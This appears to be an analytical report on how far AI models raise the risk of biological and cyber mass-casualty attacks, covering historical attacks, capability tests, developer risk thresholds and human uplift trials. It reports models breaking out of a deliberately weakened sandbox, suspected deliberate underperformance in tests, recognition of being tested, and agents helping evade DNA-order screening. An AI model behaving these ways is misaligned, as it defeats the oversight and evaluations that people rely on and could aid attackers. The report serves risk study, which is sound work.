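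Manheim and Lewis list the 1977 influenza pandemic, which infected millions, as a probable escape from research or a vaccine trial, though its origin is still disputed. If they are right, one mistake with a contagious virus infected far more people than all the deliberate attacks on their list. Aum and the sender of the letters both used anthrax, which doesn't normally spread from person to person. The low death toll from past attacks is therefore weak evidence about what a contagious agent would do.

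### Why cyberattacks have killed so few

Computer attacks have disrupted the lives of millions of people, yet almost nobody has a death certificate that mentions one.

| Attack | Disruption | Confirmed deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine's power grid, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers without electricity for up to six hours | None |
| Ukraine's power grid, December 2016 | Part of Kyiv without electricity for about an hour | None |
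| WannaCry, May 2017 | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries; some 19,000 medical appointments cancelled in England | None |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Businesses and public services in Ukraine and beyond; about $10 billion in damage | None |
| Ransomware at Synnovis, London, June 2024 | Blood tests for several hospitals; more than 10,000 appointments postponed | One, with other causes |

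Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In 2025, a London hospital trust disclosed that a patient had died unexpectedly during a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which processed blood tests for hospitals in the city. A long wait for a blood test was one of several causes. In 2020, a woman died after ransomware disabled a hospital in Düsseldorf and her ambulance had to go to another one, but German prosecutors concluded that she would probably have died anyway.

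Most of the attackers did not want to kill anyone. Criminals wanted a ransom, and the governments blamed for the other attacks seem to have wanted money or to damage an enemy's economy. People also recovered quickly. Ukrainian engineers drove to substations and switched the power back on by hand, and within hours a security researcher found a way to stop WannaCry from spreading. At least one case is more worrying. In 2017 hackers got into the safety system meant to prevent explosions and gas leaks at a Saudi petrochemical plant, but an error in their software caused the plant to shut down.

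Deaths from such attacks are also easy to miss. Researchers at the University of Minnesota found that about three in 100 older Americans admitted to hospital normally die there, compared with about four in 100 during a ransomware attack. A hospital that admits 300 such patients during an attack would have 12 deaths instead of nine. Chance alone often moves the number by three, so staff could not tell from the count that the attack had killed anyone. The researchers had to combine data from many attacks to estimate that ransomware had killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021.

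Power cuts also cause deaths that official counts miss. New York City officials attributed a handful of deaths to the blackout of August 2003, which was not caused by hackers, but a later comparison with normal death rates put the number at about 90. The true death toll of cyberattacks is therefore certainly higher than the confirmed one, perhaps by hundreds or more, but nothing suggests that it approaches 100,000.

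Aum tried to kill thousands of people with bacteria and failed. Hardly any hackers have tried to kill on that scale, so the small number of deaths from hacking is weak evidence that they couldn't.

### Whether attackers lack skill or information

Bleek says the head of Aum's biological programme lacked tacit knowledge of bacteria, meaning practical skill that is learned by doing and that written instructions do not convey. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation at George Mason University, has made the best-known case that attackers fail more often for lack of such skill and good organisation than for lack of information. In her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), she examined government programmes and Aum's, partly by interviewing people who had worked in them. She found that trained scientists with detailed instructions often couldn't repeat other people's work until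 someone experienced joined them. Secrecy and poor management made this worse by keeping apart people who could have helped one another.

Practical skill does spread, but mostly when the people who have it move. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Kempkey and colleagues say that criminals and fighters have so far passed on human skill, not knowledge from AI.

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey think this barrier is overstated, and that safety tests which rely on it give false comfort. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, December 2025), they note that a Norwegian ultranationalist carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb, and that scientists have already written down the steps for producing some viruses. They also present conversations with three models from 2024, made by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. They report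 that the models gave accurate guidance on producing live poliovirus, and conclude that models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

The Norwegian, Anders Behring Breivik, is a weaker example than he appears. His bomb relied on chemistry, the field where Danzig says a recipe helps most, and it killed eight of his 77 victims. He shot nearly all the others. His manifesto also recommended anthrax, but Bleek says there is no evidence that he obtained any.

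The conversations are more relevant, and today's models are far more capable than the three tested. But the conversations show only that a model can give correct answers. No beginner used those answers to make a virus in a laboratory, and the two sides disagree about whether one could.

Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes from people who actually tried to make weapons, but it is old. The programmes she studied began before anyone could order long stretches of DNA cheaply, and before a beginner could describe a failed experiment to an AI model and get a sensible suggestion within seconds. Experienced colleagues helped those scientists partly by answering questions, which a model can also do, but it can't do the lab work by hand. So the dispute is largely about how much of a biologist's skill people can put into words. AI might also let one person do work that used to take a team, and someone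 working alone has fewer of the organisational problems she describes.

Righetti classes the laboratory work as a hard step, but rates the agreement among his sources as medium and the evidence as limited. Trials in which novices attempt laboratory work test this more directly, and Chan and colleagues conclude from them that tacit knowledge and physical work remain substantial barriers. These trials support Ouagrham-Gormley's argument better than the old programmes do, although the results apply only to the AI models used in them.

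### What 50 years without a disaster can tell us

*Bioterrorism* (2022) found 33 biological attacks by terrorists between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people in total.

Suppose the chance of such an attack was the same every year, *p*. The chance of 50 years without one is then (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. If *p* is 1%, this comes to 61%, so 50 years without an attack would not be surprising. If *p* is 5.8%, it falls to 5%, which statisticians often treat as the point where a result becomes hard to believe. The record is therefore good evidence against a risk above about 6% a year, but poor evidence against a much lower one. Dividing three by the number of years gives nearly the same limit.

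Righetti's estimates show how little the record of past attacks settles. He puts the chance of a deliberate epidemic at 0.15% a year without AI and 1.05% with it. If the lower figure had been right all along, there would have been a 93% chance of going 50 years without such an epidemic. With the higher figure, the chance would still have been 59%. Righetti expects an average of 2,000 deaths a year even without AI, which is thousands of times the historical average. The record doesn't refute this estimate, because nearly all of those deaths would come from an event that might happen once in several centuries.

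The calculation also assumes that *p* stays the same. If a new technology changes it, only the years since the change count in full.

| Years without an attack | Chance of this if the risk is 1% a year | Highest yearly risk that still fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 61% | 5.8% |
| 20 | 82% | 14% |
| 2 | 98% | 78% |

Skilled scientists have been able to build viruses from DNA they order for very roughly twenty years. AI companies first said somewhat less than two years ago that they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. Two years without a mass-casualty biological attack can't rule out a risk as high as 78% a year, though nobody believes it is that high. The earlier years are still useful evidence if AI changes only part of the problem. Someone who thinks that AI multiplies the risk by seven, as in Righetti's estimate, can multiply the old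 limit by seven too, but the new limit would be about 40% a year.

The record contains even fewer attempts than years. Bleek knows of only two efforts outside governments to make biological weapons that spread through the air, or anthrax weapons of any kind: Aum's and the 2001 letters. Neither killed 50 people. By the same arithmetic, two failures in two attempts are compatible with a chance of success as high as 78% per attempt. The low death toll is therefore good evidence that few people have seriously tried. The evidence that others would fail if they tried comes from what went wrong for Aum and from how slowly even governments learned to do better.

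## What AI systems can do in tests of biology and hacking

Nearly all recorded attacks happened before capable models existed, so they can't show how much AI has changed the risk. Tests of the models are more direct evidence. Schmidt predicted in London that AI would find unknown flaws in software and discover new kinds of biology. By the end of 2026 it had done both, although the new biology was harmless. It is harder to say how much closer this brings anyone to killing many people, because each test covers only part of what an attacker would have to do.

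### Questions about failed experiments

The best-known biology test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, according to *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Virologists wrote the questions, which are about practical laboratory work, such as why an experiment failed and how to fix it. In the full version, 172 of the 279 questions require interpreting an image, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The test is therefore partly about tacit knowledge, or at least the part that people can put into words and pictures.

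Each question comes with several statements, and an answer counts as correct only if the test-taker picks every true statement and no false one. This makes the scores look low. Someone who judged each of five statements correctly 75% of the time would get about 24% of the questions right.

Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them. Newer models do better still:

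| Test-taker | Date | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virologists, in their own specialities | 2025 | About 22% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 58% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | About 61% |

The last two scores come from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on a revised version of the test that makes answers harder to guess by shortcuts, so shortcuts probably explain little of its success. High scores could also come from memorised answers, so OpenAI has also used 350 virology questions that SecureBio kept unpublished. In August 2025, all the models OpenAI tested beat the human average of 40% on these questions, according to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). That average is nearly twice the human average on the other test, so scores on the two tests aren't comparable.

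Progress has been uneven lately. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on a test about dangerous human pathogens, but worse on one about molecular biology and another about highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio saw no "distinct step change" in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities.

### Tasks with several steps

Some newer tests give an AI agent a whole task instead of questions to answer. In one SecureBio test, the agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool using only the scientific papers about it. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards built tools that achieved 78% to 107% of the published tools' performance, depending on the task.

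Another SecureBio test is more worrying because it measures how well an agent can get around the checks that companies run on DNA orders. The same version scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. Screening is a weaker defence if models can help people evade it. However, the agents only had to get past the software, and nobody placed an order.

AI has even had some success with physical work. Chan and colleagues describe laboratory trials in which a small OpenAI model wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled the intended pieces of DNA. Someone would still have to buy, load and repair such a robot. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that Sequitur Research, another outside tester, asked GPT-6.2 Astra to carry out a longer workflow on three harmless organisms, but only in simulation. A simulation may leave out the spills,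 contamination and faulty equipment that cause trouble in real laboratories.

### Proteins and viruses designed by AI

AI's harmless discoveries in biology include new proteins that could become medicines. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to five different targets in laboratory tests. Specialised biology models supplied some of the sequences and helped to choose which designs to test.

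AI-designed viruses come closer to what Schmidt feared. In 2025 researchers used two models trained on DNA, Evo and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They tried roughly 300 designs, 16 of which produced working viruses. The researchers still had to choose a small, thoroughly studied virus as a template, train the models further on its relatives, throw out unpromising designs, have the DNA made and test it in bacteria. The new genomes differed substantially from known ones, but Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis which found that Evo 2's working viruses stay within a narrow range around existing viruses.

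In August 2026 a team at Stanford reported that it had designed a virus with generative AI. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) call this the first time the technology had created an organism not seen in nature. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 16 viruses from the year before, unless they mean the same line of research.

None of this shows that AI can design a virus that infects people, because bacteriophages can't infect human cells. Researchers can also try hundreds of designs on bacteria and quickly see which work. Testing whether a new virus spreads between people would require infecting people, and animals are a slow and imperfect substitute. Evo 2 is also poor at reproducing the large-scale organisation of genomes, which presumably matters more for organisms with longer genomes. Still, a model has now written whole genomes that work,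 which people could reasonably have doubted was possible a few years ago.

### Flaws that nobody had reported

The prediction about software is easier to check, and it has clearly come true. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for vetted security specialists. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the web browser Firefox. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated them high severity and has begun releasing fixes. OpenAI also says the model helped it write working attack code for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

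The Firefox result is better evidence than OpenAI's Linux figures, because Firefox's maintainers judged the flaws themselves, while the Linux figures are OpenAI's own count. OpenAI has reported 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers and proposed repairs.

Mozilla has had a similar experience with Anthropic's models. Brian Grinstead, a senior engineer there, said that work with each successive Claude model had left fewer and subtler bugs to find, yet Claude Mythos 5.2 did roughly twice as well as Mythos 5.1 on Mozilla's measures of bug discovery. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes him and also describes a test in which Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 already published flaws. That result is weaker evidence of the model's ability to find zero-days, since its training data may have included descriptions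 of some of the flaws.

The same ability helps defenders. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, although many may have been too minor to count as zero-days. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, but each repair leaves fewer of them.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to get from one computer to the next, steal passwords and take control of more of the network. To test whether AI systems can do this, the UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated network that an attacker can take over only by completing 32 steps. In April 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version did so in 6 of 10.

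The number of successes doubled within weeks, but ten attempts are very few. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear by luck more than a third of the time. A small improvement at each step would also be enough to double the success rate. If all the steps were equally hard and the model had one try at each, raising its success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would raise its chance of finishing from three in ten to six in ten.

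The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-defended real one. Nobody was watching for intruders, many of the usual security tools were missing, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. If the staff of a real network had a 5% chance of noticing an intruder at each step, and shut it out when they did, the intruder would get through all 32 steps unnoticed only 19% of the time. A model that succeeds in 60% of simulated attacks would then succeed in about 12% of real ones.

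An attacker who tried ten such networks would still have about a 71% chance of taking over at least one. That is good enough for a criminal who wants a ransom and doesn't care who pays it, but less useful to someone who wants to cut off power to a particular city, or several essential services at once.

Two outside groups tested OpenAI's newest flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the UK institute placed it among the most capable models at hacking, but that the security company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

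### Where developers say their models stand

OpenAI and Anthropic have both set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's two levels are High and Critical. Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2.

| Threshold | Roughly what it means | Where models stand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | The model could meaningfully help a novice make a known weapon | GPT-6.2 Astra treated as reaching it |
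| OpenAI, Critical in biology and chemistry | It could help an expert make a highly dangerous new agent, or do the work without people | No released model |
| OpenAI, High in hacking | It removes major obstacles to attacking on a large scale | GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| OpenAI, Critical in hacking | It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra |
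| Anthropic, CB-1 | It could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 treated as reaching it |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | It could stand in for the rare experts that anyone developing a new weapon would need | No released model |

The developers largely make these judgements themselves, often as a precaution. OpenAI first applied its High level in biology in July 2025, in its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The early High ratings therefore mean only that OpenAI couldn't rule out this risk.

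The Critical rating in hacking has firmer evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By the time it released the model in September, it had concluded that Astra had. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that, among other results, Astra found several flaws in an operating system with extra protection and combined them to turn an ordinary user account into one with complete control of the machine. The model actually did this, but taking control of a machine is still far from causing mass casualties.

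Anthropic is less sure about CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 says the company judges "with some uncertainty" that the model falls short of this threshold. The company reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with that decision but complains that Anthropic doesn't say what result would have changed its mind. Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in 2026, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so it may have judged recent models against a different standard from earlier ones.

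In one test of Mythos 5.2, expert teams had 16 hours to write research plans with the model's help. The topics were bacteriophages and rare earths, presumably chosen as harmless substitutes for weapons. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for teams using Opus 5.5. No teams worked without the model, so the time saved is a guess. Even if the guess is right, saving time is of little use if the plans are unworkable, and no plan has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing the literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

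Outside testers are some check on the companies. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, sent OpenAI its first findings four days later and finished its report on 13 November, four days before the release. It found that an early version, with its separate biological filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade DNA screening, whereas earlier models had refused them all. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had blocked such requests throughout, but the model's own refusals matter if somebody gets past the filters.

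OpenAI has begun to prepare for a model that reaches the Critical level in biology, and is working out four scenarios to guide its safeguards. This suggests that it takes the possibility seriously, though it has not said when such a model might arrive.

### How far to trust the scores

A determined user can get better results from a model than a test shows. Chan and colleagues note that software which lets a model plan, use tools and act on the results can make it more capable. A tester with little time may not find the best setup. Refusals also distort scores. A model that refuses half the questions and gets 60% of the others right scores 30% if refusals count as wrong answers and 60% if testers leave them out. SecureBio leaves them out, which gives a better idea of what someone could get from a model after removing its safeguards.

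A model may also underperform because it recognises that it is being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra held back in some biology tests, because Sequitur Research found large improvements while two leading experts judged it weak at thinking up threats. His suspicion is reasonable, but the mixed results are weak evidence for it, because these testers measured different things and a model can get better at laboratory work without getting better at thinking up threats.

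Test awareness also makes good behaviour harder to interpret. Anthropic put its models in a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened, and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of cases, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Yet Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, more often produced text suggesting they were in a test than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Mythos 5.2 may be less restrained when it doesn't detect signs of a test, in which case the fall from 39% to 3.1% would overstate the improvement.

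High biology scores can make a model look more dangerous than it is. The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes it as a measure of knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. A written question includes the relevant facts and a list of possible answers. A beginner in a laboratory may not notice the important details, and so may not mention them to the model.

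The virologists' own results show that scores on the test are only loosely related to practical success. They scored about 22%, yet they work with viruses for a living. They have manual skill, colleagues, equipment and time to try again, none of which the test measures. A model's score of 61% therefore does not mean that it makes its user nearly three times as capable as a virologist.

Ordinary users also have less access than the testers. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but only organisations that Anthropic has approved can use Mythos directly. Its other business customers can use Mythos only through Claude Security, a service that scans code for flaws. Fable blocks most biology research tasks, and an older model, Opus 5, answers instead. Someone who found a way around the safeguards could get more help, but would still have to obtain the materials and do the laboratory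 work.

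## Trials of whether AI makes people better at biological work

A model can outscore virologists on a written test and still be of little use to a beginner in the laboratory, so researchers can find out whether it helps only by watching people work with it. They have published a handful of trials since 2024, with results ranging from no measurable benefit to a several-fold improvement.

### How an uplift trial works

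Researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. If volunteers chose their own group, the keener ones might choose AI and then do better because they were keen rather than because of the AI. The internet-only group is needed because much of biology is already explained on Wikipedia and YouTube, so a volunteer who succeeds with AI might have succeeded without it.

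The researchers also decide beforehand what will count as success. Someone who measures 20 things can expect about one to look statistically significant by chance, and may be tempted to report that one. Ideally, the people who grade the results don't know who used AI.

Researchers cannot let volunteers make a dangerous virus, so they use substitute tasks. Some researchers ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with harmless materials. Others ask for a written plan, which experts grade. Both methods are imperfect, because a harmless virus may be easier to make than a dangerous one, and a plan that impresses the graders may fail in practice.

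The two best-known early studies, both from 2024, assessed written work. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without AI models from the summer of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value for the difference between the plans as 0.64, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies are weak evidence about today's models, which are far more capable.

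### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit in Massachusetts, ran the largest trial so far in a real laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. None had more than two weeks' experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

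The volunteers worked alone and couldn't ask anyone for help by email or chat. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from a list that included useless ones. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous answers, so the result can't be due to those filters.

Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence, a harmless imitation of how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the team registered in advance, was completing all three.

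| Task | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people completed the core sequence with AI and five without it. The team had lowered the threshold for success in virus production because it had supplied only a small amount of DNA. It made this change after the study ended but before the analysts knew who had used AI.

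None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. The difference in cell growing comes closest, and the people with AI also finished that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell growing was significant, at 80% against 62.5%. But excluding dropouts makes the groups less comparable, and the team tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance of a fluke. AI users were ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked, which is a more consistent sign that AI helped.

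### What nine completions can rule out

With only nine completions, the comparison is very imprecise. The results are consistent with true completion rates from about 2% to 13% with AI and from about 3% to 14% without it. The observed rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut people's chances to about a quarter or multiplied them by more than two and a half. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

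Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, their trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. They would have needed roughly 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. The researchers planned it assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the sequence without AI and 40.4% with it, a gap of 21.6 percentage points. The interval around the observed gap has an upper limit of 6.9 points in AI's favour.

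After the trial, the team combined the results of all five tasks in one model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is about an 85% chance that it helps at all. For the whole core sequence, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. These are probably the best estimates available because they use far more of the data, but the team had not planned this analysis before the trial.

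A few able people accounted for most of the success. In the internet group, 14 people assembled the DNA and nine produced the virus. If the two results were unrelated, fewer than two people would be expected to do both, but at least five did. Volunteers with higher scores on a reasoning test were more likely to succeed at growing cells. An attack needs only one capable person, so AI's effect on the most able beginners may matter more than its average effect. The trial provides very little information about those beginners.

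Righetti is one of the trial's two senior authors. His estimate of the risk of a deliberate epidemic, described earlier, assumed that AI would raise the share of science graduates who could make an influenza virus from 1% to 11%. The trial showed no sign of such a large effect, though Active Site notes that influenza is generally harder to build than the virus it used. In Righetti's calculation, if AI instead multiplied graduates' success by 1.32, the yearly chance that one of them releases a virus would rise from 0.16% to 0.21%. With the upper limit of 2.35, it would rise to about 0.38%. His own figure with AI was 3.4%, partly because he also assumed that more people would try.

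### Wrong answers and clumsy questions

The models were most useful when people needed step-by-step instructions, as they did for growing cells. To help people assemble DNA, the models had to analyse sequences and recommend particular fragments and chemicals, and they often got these wrong. People with AI ordered their first materials sooner than people without it, but took about as long to order the right ones. Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times.

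SecureBio and RAND have since studied the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) concludes that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. It also finds that 2026 models give accurate advice more often. These findings weaken the trial as evidence for Ouagrham-Gormley's view that practical skill is the main obstacle, because better models would remove at least some of the difficulty. But a beginner still has to carry out good advice, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models.

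The volunteers may also have used the models badly. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment can be much more informative than a beginner's description. Four hours of training in how to use AI may not have been enough. However, the heaviest users weren't clearly more successful. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it.

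People without AI overestimated how much it would have helped them. Between weeks two and eight, they became more confident that it would have helped, while those with AI became less confident that it was helping.

A smaller laboratory study gave a result more favourable to AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no experience of such work to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

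The staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the two groups harder to compare. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports that three of the five without AI succeeded, but the attempts it describes add up to two successes.

### Larger gains at a computer

People gain much more from AI when the whole task is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biological problems, ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming tasks that took up to 13 hours. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high.

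On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while virologists scored 22%. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets that both groups attempted. The comparison may favor the novices, because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The models usually scored even higher without human help. On a test of molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%. The novices evidently ignored some good advice or failed to ask for it, as the laboratory volunteers may have done.

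One weakness of the study is that access to AI was only partly random. Ten people without a scientific background did most of the question sets, alternating between having AI and not having it. On the long virology problem, the people without AI did slightly better, at 58% against 53%. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because they had given everyone the most important scientific paper, which left less for AI to find. They had also accidentally omitted part of the instructions. Still, the gains on most of the other problems were large and unlikely to be due to chance.

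Answering questions is easier than planning an attack from start to finish. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, asked more than 500 people to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Participants in the biological part had taken at least one college course in the subject but had no degree in it. They planned for an imaginary lone attacker who had $7,500 and wanted at least 100 casualties. Some participants used an unnamed frontier model that was not yet public, and experts graded the plans without knowing which had been written with its help.

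The team found no material uplift in biology. It did find some for radiological weapons, and says it added safeguards and retested the model before release. But it counted an improvement only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch with AI and for plans that people revised with it. A smaller benefit in biology could easily have gone uncounted. The graders, who were technical and security experts, thought the biological plans written with the model had little chance of causing mass casualties. The lower of the two groups' average estimates was 2.6%.

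### Whether beginners are the wrong people to study

Nearly all these participants were beginners, but some researchers, including Lentzos, think AI matters more when skilled people use it. Someone who already works in a laboratory can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the experts' accuracy improved more than three times as much as the students', although both gains could be due to chance.

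Beginners matter because there are so many of them. Righetti counts 20 million science graduates and 150,000 laboratory biologists with doctorates. If AI enabled one more in every 100 of those graduates to make a virus, that would add 200,000 capable people, which is more than the number of biologists. Most of those 200,000 would never try, but a trial that found even a small effect on beginners would still be important.

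Anthropic has tested experts on written tasks. In 2025 it reported that biologists with doctorates scored about twice as well at planning how to reconstruct a virus with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers one trial on virology protocols and another on plans for a biological catastrophe. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5.

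Nobody produced a complete protocol, and in the catastrophe trial the graders found no plan that had both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed. Users of Opus 4.6 made more errors than users of the older Opus 4.5, so a difference of one error may mean little. The improvement with Mythos Preview is larger, but an expert whose plan contains four critical errors still has to find and correct them.

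Anthropic already treats its best models as having reached its CB-1 threshold, so its assessments focus on whether models can replace experts or speed up their work, as MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out. The reviewers urge the company to do more testing with people. Anthropic later tested Mythos 5.2 with teams of experts, but the test had no comparison group without AI.

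No published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experienced biologists in a laboratory. Experts could probably complete the Active Site tasks without AI, which would leave no room to improve their success rate. Romero-Severson and colleagues had a similar problem even with beginners, most of whom managed the task with some help. A trial with experts would have to measure how quickly they worked, or ask them to do something new. A post for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, adds that expert teams are harder to recruit, that success in original research is harder to define, and that dangerous subjects require closer supervision. The post, by one of the people who ran the Active Site trial, argues that researchers should start piloting such studies now.

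### Why the results differ

| Study | Design | Participants | Models | Outcome | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAND, 2024 | Random; written attack plans | 15 teams | From summer 2023 | No significant difference | p = 0.64 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | AI compared with internet; written answers | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | GPT-4 | Accuracy up 0.88 points in 10 for experts, 0.25 for students | Not significant |
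| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Random; laboratory | 10 novices | ChatGPT o1 | First-time success for 3 of 5 with AI, 1 of 5 without | Easily due to chance |
| Hong and colleagues | Random; eight weeks in a laboratory | 153 novices | Mid-2025 frontier models | 5.2% completed the core sequence with AI, 6.6% without | Ratio 0.79 (0.24–2.62); typical task 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Partly random; computer tasks | 57 novices | Mostly mid-2025 frontier models | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |
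| Gupta and colleagues, biology only | AI compared with internet; written attack plans | 139 non-experts | Unnamed, not yet released | No material uplift | Smaller gains did not count |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Models compared; written virology protocols | Biologists with doctorates | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 4.3, 6.6 and 5.6 critical errors | Newer Opus did worse than older |

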